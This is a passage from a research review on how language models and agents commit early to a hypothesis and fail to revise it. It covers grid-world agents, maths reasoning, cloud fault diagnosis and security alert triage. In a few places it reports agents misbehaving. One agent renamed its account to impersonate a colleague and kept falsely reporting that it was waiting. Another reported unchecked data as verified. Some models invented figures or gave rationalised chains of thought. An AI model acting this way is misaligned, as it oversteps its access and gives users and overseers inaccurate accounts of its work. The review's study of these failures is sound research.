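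Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied commitment in an agent, gpt-oss-20b, that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a grid drawn as text. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned and chose one of four directions. It did not see its earlier steps, so it carried no conclusions from one move to the next.

In one study, researchers interrupted a model's reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it choose a direction each time. The average probability of the direction it eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. They defined commitment as the point after which the favoured direction never changed, which came at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. The model switched directions six times on average before that point. Where they could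 find an explicit commitment in the text, the forced choice had almost always stabilised earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

The switches rarely came with a corrected view of the facts. Okcu and colleagues separately asked the model six questions about the current state of the grid, such as whether it held the key. The model changed its favoured direction 682 times, and at least one of its six answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right in only 14 of those changes (2.1%). In 66 of the 161 cases where it moved from a best direction to a worse one, all six answers were right throughout.

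This is weaker evidence of a disconnect than it sounds. The prompt contained all the facts, so the model had little to discover about the key or the walls. It had to work out a route, and it could change that route without changing any of those six answers. Three examples are more troubling because the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway.

The *belief-action gap* of the title is the value an agent loses by not taking the action that looks best given its own estimated belief:

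R = max over a′ of E[g(s, a′)] − E[g(s, a)]

Here a is the action taken, g(s, a) is the value to the agent of where that action leads from state s, and the average is over the states that a probe finds likely. Reasoning cut R, the average gap, from 0.467 to 0.268, although the probes located the agent less precisely afterwards. g is also an estimate, fitted to the model's own choices. It predicted 29% of new choices before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the fall in R may therefore reflect g fitting the model's choices better after reasoning.

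At 201 points in the reasoning, they added one sentence saying that the model's second most probable direction was correct. When the probability of the eventual action was below 0.7, the model switched every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases, whereas a neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases overall. So "commitment" here describes the course the reasoning took without interference, and a single assertion could usually change it. Editing the activations worked far less well. Pushing them towards a chosen action succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push.

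### The first step and the initial belief

If a model commits early, the beginning of its reasoning should predict its final answer. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 chains of thought for each of 60 competition maths problems. They took the text up to the first "Alternatively" as the first step and asked the model to answer from that alone. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, final accuracy was 40% lower when the first-step answer was wrong. Across chains of thought, the correctness of the first-step answer and that of the final answer had a correlation of 0.60.

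Differences in difficulty explain part of this, as they may for Chakrabarti's clusters of false claims. Liao and colleagues excluded problems that the model always or never solved and sorted the rest into three bands by difficulty. The drop remained in every band (43% in the hardest, 33% in the easiest), though problems within a band still differ in difficulty.

They also altered the first step. They started the model's response with a correct written solution, minus the sentences that stated the answer. In a second version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. This change lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. A polished solution with one wrong number is more persuasive than most first steps, so these drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary early slip. Even when Qwen3-8B started from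 the correct solution, followed by the word "Alternatively", it ended with a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time.

A commitment can also come from a belief that the model has before it sees any evidence. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points out that such a belief B can act twice on a question Q, once when the model writes the reasoning R and again when it draws the answer A from it:

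P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

Making a model reason before it answers does not remove bias from either the reasoning or the answer. The bias can make the reasoning one-sided, or it can lead the model to an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for this with ordinary questions, asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered "Yes" to both, or "No" to both, with a plausible argument each time. Early evidence suggests that these models have a built-in bias towards one of the two words and then produce reasoning to justify it. The rate of these contradictory answers was as high as 13% in production models, but 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched on.

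Those two rates are the best evidence in this area that reasoning models rationalise less. However, the test only detects models that contradict themselves, so a model that wrongly favours X whichever way round the question is asked will pass.

*DERELAB* (2026) tests models on rules with exceptions, adding information over several turns. The new information supports or contradicts the model's earlier conclusions. The paper reports a statistically significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. With at least 9,000 judged turns per model, very small effects can reach significance, including a gap of 0.008 in one model.

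### Recovery from an inserted error

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models can recognise a bad thought and whether they can recover from one. They used distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of bad thought: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question. They first asked the models to judge each thought, then placed the same text at the start of the models' own reasoning and let them continue.

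Yang and colleagues found that larger models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but usually continued with such a thought once it was inserted into their own reasoning. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. This resembles the self-correction blind spot, although Tsui found little or none of it in reasoning models. The results may differ because Tsui inserted single mistakes, while Yang and colleagues inserted whole passages of reasoning.

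The result is less clear for wrong solutions, which most closely resemble a mistaken hypothesis. Models recovered poorly from these too, but they were also bad at recognising them when asked, and were worse at judging a wrong solution than at solving the problem from scratch. For an agent, this favours repeating an investigation over rereading its report.

Telling the models to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 when that text was a wrong solution or a full-length misdirecting one, but accuracy still reached at most half its normal level.

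Larger models did not reliably do better. When the inserted text was the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model did 1.3 times as well as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Results were more encouraging on LaBoR, Liao and colleagues' recovery benchmark. It has 53 maths problems, each with a wrong first step from which two small models failed to recover. For most models, the wrong step lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 points, or roughly two to six extra failures. Qwen3-235B, the best-performing model, was unaffected.

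Two of the models in LaBoR were trained further from the same distilled 32-billion-parameter model. Both became much better at solving the problems, but they also lost more from a wrong first step (9.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the original model).

A model can reach the correct final answer after an inserted error without correcting the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes "silent bypass", in which the model continues as if the altered step were absent, from self-correction, in which it notices the mistake and repairs it. An evaluation that measures only accuracy counts both as recovery. An agent that silently bypasses a false statement leaves it in the context, where a later step may use it.

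Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models because, as in Tsui's tests, outsiders usually can't write into a closed model's output. Liao and colleagues point out that a model may treat a wrong step in the user's message as part of the question, so putting the step there is a different test.

### Training models to recover

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make early commitment worse. Gai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. At some stages of training, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When they made it write explanations, it solved 59 of 100 problems and its explanations contained 169 flaws. A version that had kept its reasoning solved 98, with two flaws in its explanations.

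The researchers expected hard problems to discourage early guessing, but found that they encouraged it. On hard problems the model seldom produces reasoning that builds up to the answer, so training has little such reasoning to reward. To counter this, the researchers interrupted each attempt during training and penalised high early confidence. This raised accuracy on hard Countdown problems by 42 percentage points, to 3.2 times the result of ordinary training, which implies a rise from about 19% to 61%. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by 6.6 points on a set of competition maths problems. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the gain would carry over to a frontier model.

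Planting artificial mistakes in training examples seems to help less. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on corrections of planted errors meant to cover the plausible ones, but the models still did not learn to correct themselves. Tsui's training, which did reduce the blind spot, used worked reasoning rather than planted errors. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts training from the beginnings of a model's own failed attempts, so the mistakes are ones the model actually makes.

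The one direct comparison for agents is *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). It collected 191 partial runs that contained a failed tool call and had two versions of a model, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without, take the next step from each. The version with reinforcement learning fixed the call in 41.4% of cases, and the version without it in 27.2%. Even the better version failed to fix more than half of the calls, though a failed call is easier to notice than a wrong hypothesis.

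### When "wait, let me check" changes the answer

Reasoning models often write that they are going to check something. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared successive answers within the same chain of thought in eight models, and over 90% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier answer. The models also rechecked their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

If a model's first answers are right 90% of the time, a perfect checker would confirm 90% of them, so a high confirmation rate alone isn't evidence that the model's checking fails to catch errors. High accuracy could also explain the flat confidence that Scalena and colleagues found after the commitment boundary, because nearly all of those answers were right.

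*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps in 314 reasoning traces and found that the model's answer didn't change during any of them. The paper argues that the model wasn't really checking its work in these steps, because real checking should have found at least one mistake. But the researchers had already classified these steps as confabulated, so their selection nearly guaranteed that the answer wouldn't change.

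Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every point where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These moments made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% in the others. The claim in their abstract that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts of belief is too strong for a ratio of about two to one. The moments also didn't reliably coincide with a shift. They came before the change in the probe in some cases and after it in others, and the pattern depended on the model, the dataset and the window size.

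A model's answer does sometimes change during reasoning. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose above 90%. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and the probe and the text both moved to another answer. Stopping the model earlier because it looked certain would have given the wrong answer.

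Researchers can judge the value of written checks more directly in inserted-error tests, because they know an error is present. Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which their 70-billion-parameter model failed to recover from a short irrelevant thought. In 29 of them, the model paused at least once to re-evaluate, but it checked the details of the wrong problem without noticing that it was the wrong problem. In 16 of 30 successful cases, by contrast, the pause led the model back to the original question. Counting words such as "wait" would not have distinguished the failures from the successes.

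Asking a model to choose between its own answers does not help much either. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) tested this on cases where Qwen3-8B's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final one. On MuSR, the model picked the final answer 97.7% of the time. It chose correctly in 93.8% of the cases where only the final answer was right, and in none of the cases where only the earlier answer was right.

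## How an early hypothesis steers an agent's tool calls

In most of the experiments so far, the model had every relevant fact in its prompt before it started reasoning. An agent investigating a suspicious login starts with little more than the alert. It has to fetch the rest through tool calls, which it chooses based on what it believes at the time. An early hypothesis therefore affects which evidence the agent sees, as well as how it interprets that evidence.

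### From hypothesis to search and back

A round of an investigation starts with a hypothesis, which may be just a remark in the agent's last thought, such as "this looks like routine maintenance". The agent writes a search that makes sense if the remark is true, and the tool returns only the records that match. The agent then writes a thought about what the records mean, and that thought is in the context when it writes the next search.

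In the administrator example, the agent might next look up what the administrator did in the previous week and find five ordinary working days. This result is equally likely under both hypotheses, because an intruder who broke in that night would have left the earlier records as they were. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds should stay at 18:1 even though the result looks reassuring. To separate the hypotheses, the agent needs a search whose result would differ between them, such as a list of everything the account did after it logged in. An agent that has settled on the administrator has no particular reason to run that search.

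We can roughly estimate the effect of skipping the search. Suppose that 60% of intruders who get this far turn off logging and copy the password file, and that 2% of administrators do something that looks the same. That gives the 30:1 ratio used earlier. Of 1,000 alerts that reach odds of 18:1 in favor of being harmless, about 53 are attacks. The search would expose 32 of them and raise 19 false alarms. An agent that never runs the search closes all 1,000 alerts at 95% confidence, so it is right about 947 of them and misses all 53 attacks.

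Contrary evidence can fail to change the agent's hypothesis in this loop in four ways. The agent may never run the search that would find it. It may run the search but miss the relevant line, for example because it is among two hundred others. It may read the line and explain it away by deciding that the administrator must have turned off logging for an upgrade. Or it may write that the record does not fit the hypothesis and then continue as before.

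An agent is sometimes right to explain a record away, since administrators do turn off logging for upgrades. If it finds the approved request for the upgrade, it should return to the administrator hypothesis. The mistake is to assume there was an upgrade without looking for the request.

In three of the four cases, the trajectory contains the contrary record, so someone reading afterwards can find it. In the fourth, the agent never ran the search, and the reader has to know from another source what the search would have returned.

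### Contrary evidence in 95 failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was stored. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, although two earlier tool results contained evidence of its mistake.

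To find out how common this is, the researchers studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failures on questions that call for web searches and other tools. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, including where the fault began, whether anything in the run contradicted it before the end, and how the agents responded.

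| Contrary evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent had it in its input, and no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| No agent saw it (inferred from the total) | 1 |
| None in the run | 27 |

Contrary evidence was therefore present in 68 runs (72%). In 60 of those (88%), at least one agent had the evidence but none acted on it. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the answer noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Evidence that an agent explained away would presumably count as acknowledged, because the form has no separate entry for it. The first row also reflects only what the agents wrote, so some of that evidence may have influenced them without being mentioned.

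In 32 of the 68 runs, the agent already had the contrary evidence when it made its error. This is bad reasoning, but not necessarily a failure to revise. In the other 36 runs, the evidence arrived after the error.

In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, partly because the researchers' form asked for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. Many of the runs were also short. Two-thirds came from a system whose annotated runs had a median length of nine steps, and 18% of the way through nine steps is the second step.

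A comparison with human labels adds to the evidence that the failures began early. People had already marked the "decisive" step in each of these runs, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Where Claude chose an earlier step, the team's plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step only acted on it, as in the loop described above.

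Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the false state, and none removed all of it. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop returned in another form.

The zero is less striking than it looks, because the form records a fault whose consequences reach the final failure, and a fault that the agents had fully corrected would seldom qualify. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human annotators, the agents did correct the error at the human-labelled step but then failed because of a different one.

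The 88% figure also doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs. Suppose agents met such evidence in 1,000 runs, used it to correct themselves and succeeded in 900, and ignored it and failed in the other 100. A sample of only the failed runs would show agents ignoring the evidence every time, although they did so in only 10% of runs.

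Claude judged that restoring an agent's state to just before the fault would have saved 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and that a restored agent would have followed it again. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgments. Because models sample their output, some restored agents might have made a different plan.

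The data also have two limitations. The model provider's content filter stopped 16 of the 29 runs from one system, Magentic-One, and the surrounding program then printed an answer that no agent had given. Some of those agents might have used the contrary evidence if they had continued. The researchers checked by hand the 11 runs where Claude placed the fault later than people had, but nobody has measured how well Claude's other labels agree with a human's.

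### Anchoring in the diagnosis of cloud faults

Fault diagnosis in cloud software has been measured more thoroughly than intrusion investigation. In both tasks, the agent starts from alerts, searches logs and measurements, and works back from the symptoms to a cause. Researchers can create software faults themselves, so they know the right answer and can study successful runs as well as failed ones. One important difference is that only intrusions involve someone trying to hide.

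Cloud software often consists of many small services that call one another. When one fails, the services that depend on it slow down or return errors, so the most prominent alert may come from one of them instead of the service that failed. *Root cause analysis* means finding the component where the problem began.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six open models on 48,000 simulated failures, created by combining 300 faults in two systems with different models, workflows and ways of presenting the data. Each model had to give three ranked hypotheses, each naming a component and a type of fault. The researchers identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure in a sample of outputs, then used GPT-5 to check 3,073 runs for them. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of those runs and reported an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

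Two of the 16 failures involve premature commitment. *Anchoring bias* means fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the alternatives. *Failure to update belief* means keeping a claim that later evidence or tool output contradicts.

The most common failure was invented evidence, along with evidence too weak for the claim, according to the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the project's summary page. Both anchoring and failure to update were less common. Anchoring was more frequent in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen models, especially in runs with many steps. Failure to update belongs to a group of procedural failures that were far more frequent in Llama 3.2 and the Qwen models when they worked as agents. A model that anchors less can apparently still handle the results of its tool calls badly.

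Both failures went with wrong answers. The researchers compared p₁, the share of correct answers in runs with a given failure, with p₀, the share in runs without it:

risk difference = p₁ − p₀, relative risk = p₁ / p₀

Anchoring and failure to update each had a risk difference below −0.15 and a relative risk below 0.55 for correct answers. A drop from 33% to 18% correct, for example, would roughly match both thresholds. Only two other failures, stalled repetition and arbitrary selection of evidence, predicted wrong answers as clearly.

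These are associations, and weak models may account for part of them. Llama 3.2 was one of the two models that anchored most, and it had the lowest or joint lowest rate of fully correct diagnoses in every workflow on both systems, counting all three guesses. If a model performs poorly in general, its anchoring will be associated with wrong answers even if it causes none of them. The scoring could also penalise anchoring directly. An answer counts towards the looser measures if any of its three hypotheses is right, so a model that seriously considers only one gets little benefit from the other two.

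Elsewhere, under the same scoring, runs that blamed the component showing the symptom were, oddly, correct more often. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to runs in which one of the three hypotheses made this mistake and another was right.

The experiment by Riddell and colleagues also tests only part of the loop, because it measures how agents interpret evidence in light of a hypothesis more than how they use a hypothesis to choose evidence. The agents received all the alerts in their first prompt, and their tools mostly showed how components were connected, so the agents were almost certain to have the main evidence. This may be why tool use added so little. On the first system, the best model, Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters), had the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases when it answered in one pass, 35% when it alternated reasoning with tool calls,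 and 30% when it planned first.

The researchers also found that leaving out the conspicuous alerts about calls between services often improved the diagnosis, raising the rate of fully correct hypotheses by up to 6 or 7 percentage points. They noticed that models focused on the call relationships in these alerts and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service was running on.

### What failed investigations leave out

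In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to find the evidence themselves. They ran ten combinations of agent program and model on 500 incidents, for a total of 5,000 trajectories. For each incident, they also reconstructed how the fault had spread from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm. This let them identify evidence an agent had never looked for, which Wang and colleagues could not do from the trajectories alone.

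The detailed analysis covers four general-purpose agent programs that wrote database queries against the same store of logs, measurements and call records. In successful runs, agents tended to keep querying services on the route and to follow up on the last query's results. In failed runs, they more often left the route, returned and left again, or wrote queries that returned nothing. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because the researchers score a round by how close it comes to the faulty service, and an agent that never gets close will seldom name that service.

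ThinkDepth.ai, an open-source research agent, used about eight more rounds on average in failed investigations than in successful ones, with either of the two models tested. Claude Code used 11 more. Harder incidents probably take longer and fail more often, so the extra rounds may have done no harm. But an agent can keep searching for a long time while committed to a wrong hypothesis or stuck between several.

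In one run, the agent queried the faulty service at steps 37 to 40 without looking at its measurements. It then rechecked the symptom and reported the affected service as the cause.

Agents sometimes stop too soon, and two programs in the study stop early by design. OpenRCA commits as soon as it can produce an answer. GoS fixes its hypotheses at the start and uses its retrieval steps, at most three, on the most credible one. With the same Qwen model, they found the faulty service in 46.6% and 48.2% of incidents, while the three best programs found it in 78% to 80%. The best programs also read several times as much text, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from early commitment.

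Two of the researchers coded all 154 failed ThinkDepth.ai runs by hand to see what went wrong, and they assigned identical sets of codes to 144 of them. The table lists some of the codes and the share of failed runs that had each one. A run can have several codes.

| What the agent did | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failed runs) | Qwen3.5-plus (104 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that a fault had spread between two services without checking the calls between them | 54% | 68% |
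| Never checked the resources or restarts of a specific component | 34% | 64% |
| Never compared the incident with a healthy period before it | 26% | 52% |
| Misunderstood what a measurement meant, for example by confusing caller and callee | 86% | 62% |
| Took the loudest anomaly for the cause | 42% | 33% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite later conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |

The first three rows describe evidence the agent never sought, and the next two describe evidence it found and misread. The last row, which Lu and colleagues call *anchor lock*, is the closest to premature commitment. In these failures, the agent held on to an early idea against later evidence. This happened in 14 of Sonnet's failures and 36 of Qwen's, or about 3% and 7% of the 500 incidents each model investigated.

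Those figures may understate the influence of early hypotheses. The code applies only when conflicting evidence has turned up. If a hypothesis keeps an agent from running the search that would contradict it, the researchers record an omission instead. In a similar incident from a different set of tests, the injected fault was in a storage machine's disk and showed up only as slow responses elsewhere. The agent fixed on an advertising service that was always noisy and never looked at the machines underneath the services.

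An agent can also omit a check for reasons unrelated to any hypothesis. Lu and colleagues think Qwen has less working knowledge of this kind of diagnosis than Sonnet, and its general habits support this view. Across all ThinkDepth.ai runs, correct and incorrect, Qwen queried a specific component's resources in 16.6% and Sonnet in 82.8%. Both models began by surveying symptoms, but Sonnet then examined measurements and the system's structure, while Qwen kept reading call records and logs.

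The habit shows in the results. Qwen found 75% of resource faults and 66% of faults inside program code, while Sonnet found 94% and 93%. The two were about equal on faults in web requests, at 88% and 87%, presumably because call records and logs show those faults well enough. A model that rarely makes a certain kind of search will miss what that search would find, whatever its initial hypothesis.

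Like Wang and colleagues, the researchers coded only failed runs at first. They then applied most of the same codes to 684 ordinary runs on another benchmark, including successful ones. Every type of failure was more common in runs with wrong answers, which had an average of 3.29 different types, compared with 0.71 in runs with right answers. A defence based on these failure types also raised accuracy in all 14 set-ups they tested. But even when the agents named the right service, they only partly reconstructed the links along the fault's route, with an average score of at most 0.67 out of 1.

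### Settling across repeated runs

Wang and Lu and their colleagues worked backwards from finished runs. Mehta and Datta looked for settling while it happened, by comparing activations across repeated runs. Their measure is the average similarity of the activations h over all pairs of n runs at a given step:

similarity = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(h_i, h_j), summed over all pairs i < j

Ten runs give 45 pairs. The correlation of −0.35 with variation in run length is from step 4 and was found by scanning 55 combinations of step and layer, so the exact location is exploratory. The association also appeared in two other models, and it was stronger on a second set of questions (−0.83, at step 3).

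This probably reflects only what the model had read. The similarity of the search results the runs had collected by step 3 predicted the variation in length better than the activations did (−0.63). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text of those results, the activations added almost nothing to the prediction (a partial correlation of 0.09).

Controlling for the retrieved documents may hide some of an early hypothesis's effect, because the agent chose the searches. If the hypothesis makes ten runs search for the same thing, they will retrieve the same documents and then behave alike. The data are also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which the question itself leads every run to the same documents. The runs' search queries predicted the variation much less well than the retrieved text did (−0.24), which gives the simpler explanation some support.

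The association also appeared only on the easy questions, which were yes/no comparisons (−0.57). It was near zero (−0.02) on the hard questions, which take at least two retrieval steps and are more like an intrusion investigation.

The finding that consistently wrong runs look like correct ones is also uncertain, because many of the 21 questions it rests on may have been answered correctly in different words. Mehta and Datta report 70% accuracy for that part of the study, where an answer had to contain the expected text to be marked correct. In a later experiment on the same 100 questions, they also accepted close matches. The unmodified agent then had an accuracy of 92.3% and was consistently wrong on only 4 questions. If many of the 21 answers were in fact right, their activations would be expected to look like those of correct answers. Stability still can't establish correctness, but this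 comparison is weaker evidence for that than it first appeared.

In that later experiment, the researchers added an instruction at step 3 telling the agent to choose a reasoning strategy and follow it through. It included the words "Do not change strategies or start over". A second version added neutral text of the same length, and a third added nothing.

| Added at step 3 | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
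|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The variation is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. The instruction reduced it by 28% compared with the neutral text and by 15% compared with the unmodified agent, though the 15% reduction was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve, and it tended to fall slightly on the questions where the instruction reduced variation most (r = −0.32).

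Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction in deployed agents because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation. Their data provide little evidence about that danger because the benchmark was too easy to produce many wrong hypotheses. With the instruction, the agent stayed consistently wrong on all four questions it had been getting wrong and stayed right on 88 of the 89 it had been getting right.

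## What triage agents conclude when a search finds nothing

An agent can run a sensible search correctly and get no records back. This *empty result* differs from a failed search, which returns an error. The agent then has to decide how much the empty result should change its hypothesis.

### What an empty result is worth

In the administrator example, the odds were 18:1 in favour of harmless activity before anyone checked what the account did after logging in. Suppose the agent now searches for disabled logging and copied passwords, and finds neither. Under the earlier assumptions, this search finds nothing for 40% of intruders and 98% of administrators. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.40, or about 2.5 in favour of harmless activity. The odds rise to 44:1, and the chance of an attack falls from about 5% to about 2%.

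That calculation assumes the agent searched in the right place. If there is a 50% chance that it chose the wrong server or the wrong hour, an empty result is 70% likely if the activity came from an intruder and 99% likely if it came from an administrator. The ratio drops to 1.4, and the odds rise only to about 25:1. If the agent certainly searched the wrong place, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 18:1. A second search that repeats the mistake in different words adds no evidence, so an agent that treats its result as a new clue is double counting. An intruder who turns off logging also leaves fewer records, so in some places an empty result should raise the estimated probability of an attack.

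Agents often can't tell that a search was misdirected. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, found a commercial people-search service that returned 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president", with no error message. They gave twelve models ordinary tasks on services like this one. In 94 runs, the model ended up with no records because it had used a word that the service didn't recognise. The models tried another word in only 11 of these runs and never found one that worked. In 41% of the runs they told the user that nothing matched, though some of those answers were hedged, and in 12% they invented a figure. Adding the accepted words to the tool's machine-readable description removed the errors. (The researchers disclose a link to the company whose platform they used.)

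A missing record justifies the answer "no" only if the source is complete for everything the question covers. A full list of a conference's papers can show that no paper has a certain title, but the top 20 results of a keyword search can't. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize this difference, using pairs of questions that listed the same facts and differed only in how complete the source was. Models often treated a partial source as complete. Changing the prompt mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, in which models answered "unknown" although a complete source justified "no". A typical SIEM search is a partial source, because it covers one machine, one kind of event or one stretch of time.

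### Five ways to organise the same model

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do with empty search results in *alert triage*, the decision to close a security alert or pass it to an analyst. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, uses recorded logs from a simulated company network that was attacked over four days. The researchers replayed the logs into a live security monitoring system (SIEM), whose detection rules raised the alerts. They sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

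The agent received one alert at a time, with no other evidence. It could look up related alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns and identify machines. It then had to escalate the alert or dismiss it. The model was always OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the researchers organised it in five ways:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three tool calls and decides in a single pass.
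- ReAct runs the ordinary agent loop, with up to five tool calls.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own decision in the same context and then keeps or changes it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, writes questions that would check its decision, answers them and then keeps or changes it.

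Each approach handled every alert once, which made 6,235 investigations. The counts in the table follow from the published rates, scores and totals.

| Approach | Attacks caught (of 225) | Attacks dismissed | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 40.4% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 110 | 51.1% | 65 |
| ReAct | 109 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | 103 | 54.2% | 3 |
| CoVe | 67 | 70.2% | 69 |

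Every approach dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the simplest, Direct-Prompt, did best. More computation didn't help. CoVe used about 33,000 tokens per alert, compared with about 5,000 for Direct-Prompt, and caught half as many attacks. Self-Consistency caught slightly fewer attacks than a single ReAct run, as expected, since a majority vote helps only when most runs are right.

All five approaches caught 32 of the 225 attacks, and all five missed 26. For each of the other 167, some approaches caught the attack and others missed it. The same model with the same tools therefore often reached opposite conclusions about the same alert, depending on how the researchers had organised its work.

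### Dismissal after empty results

The agents dismissed far more attacks when none of their searches returned a record than when at least one did. The table covers the three approaches with published rates for both situations, and its counts are again reconstructed.

| Approach | Attacks dismissed, no records found | Attacks dismissed, some records found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 44 of 55 (80.0%) | 47 of 170 (27.6%) |
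| ReAct | 69 of 70 (98.6%) | 47 of 155 (30.3%) |
| Self-Refine | 50 of 52 (96.2%) | 65 of 173 (37.6%) |

ReAct missed 25 more attacks than Direct-Prompt, and the whole gap comes from investigations that found no records. When an investigation did find records, each method dismissed 47 attacks. ReAct ended with no records more often, and in those cases it dismissed all but one of the attacks.

Dismissals also became more common as empty results accumulated. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty and 11.9% after two empty results. Self-Refine's escalation rate fell from 84.2% to 49.1% after two empty results and to 18.6% after three or more.

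In these investigations, finding nothing was almost no evidence of whether an alert was an attack. Across the five approaches, the agents dismissed alerts 1,148 times without having retrieved a single record. Of these dismissals, 937 were correct and 211 (18.4%) were missed attacks. Among all the alerts, 18.0% were attacks, so an analyst who reopened the dismissed alerts would have found attacks about as often as one who picked alerts at random. The study did not report this comparison, which is calculated from its published counts.

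The count leaves out investigations that found nothing and still escalated the alert. At least 14 of these involved attacks. Including them would change the shares a little, but an empty result would still not be good evidence that an alert was harmless.

Even so, the figures don't establish that the empty results caused the dismissals. An agent that uncovers a scan with its first search has little reason to search again, so runs with several empty results tend to be ones that went badly from the start. Tsegai and colleagues use the harmless alerts as a control, because the dismissal rate for those alerts differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between investigations with and without records. But every approach dismissed at least 93% of harmless alerts overall, so the rate had little room to rise.

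Another explanation fits the ReAct figures equally well. ReAct dismissed 98.5% of all harmless alerts and 98.6% of attack alerts for which it had found nothing. It may have been inclined to dismiss every alert and changed its decision only when it found records, so the empty results may not have made dismissal more likely.

Most of the missed attacks, 391 of 602, came from investigations that had retrieved at least one record. Barring agents from closing an alert after finding nothing would have reduced the share of attacks missed from 54% to 35%, but analysts would have received 937 more harmless alerts, or about 187 for each approach.

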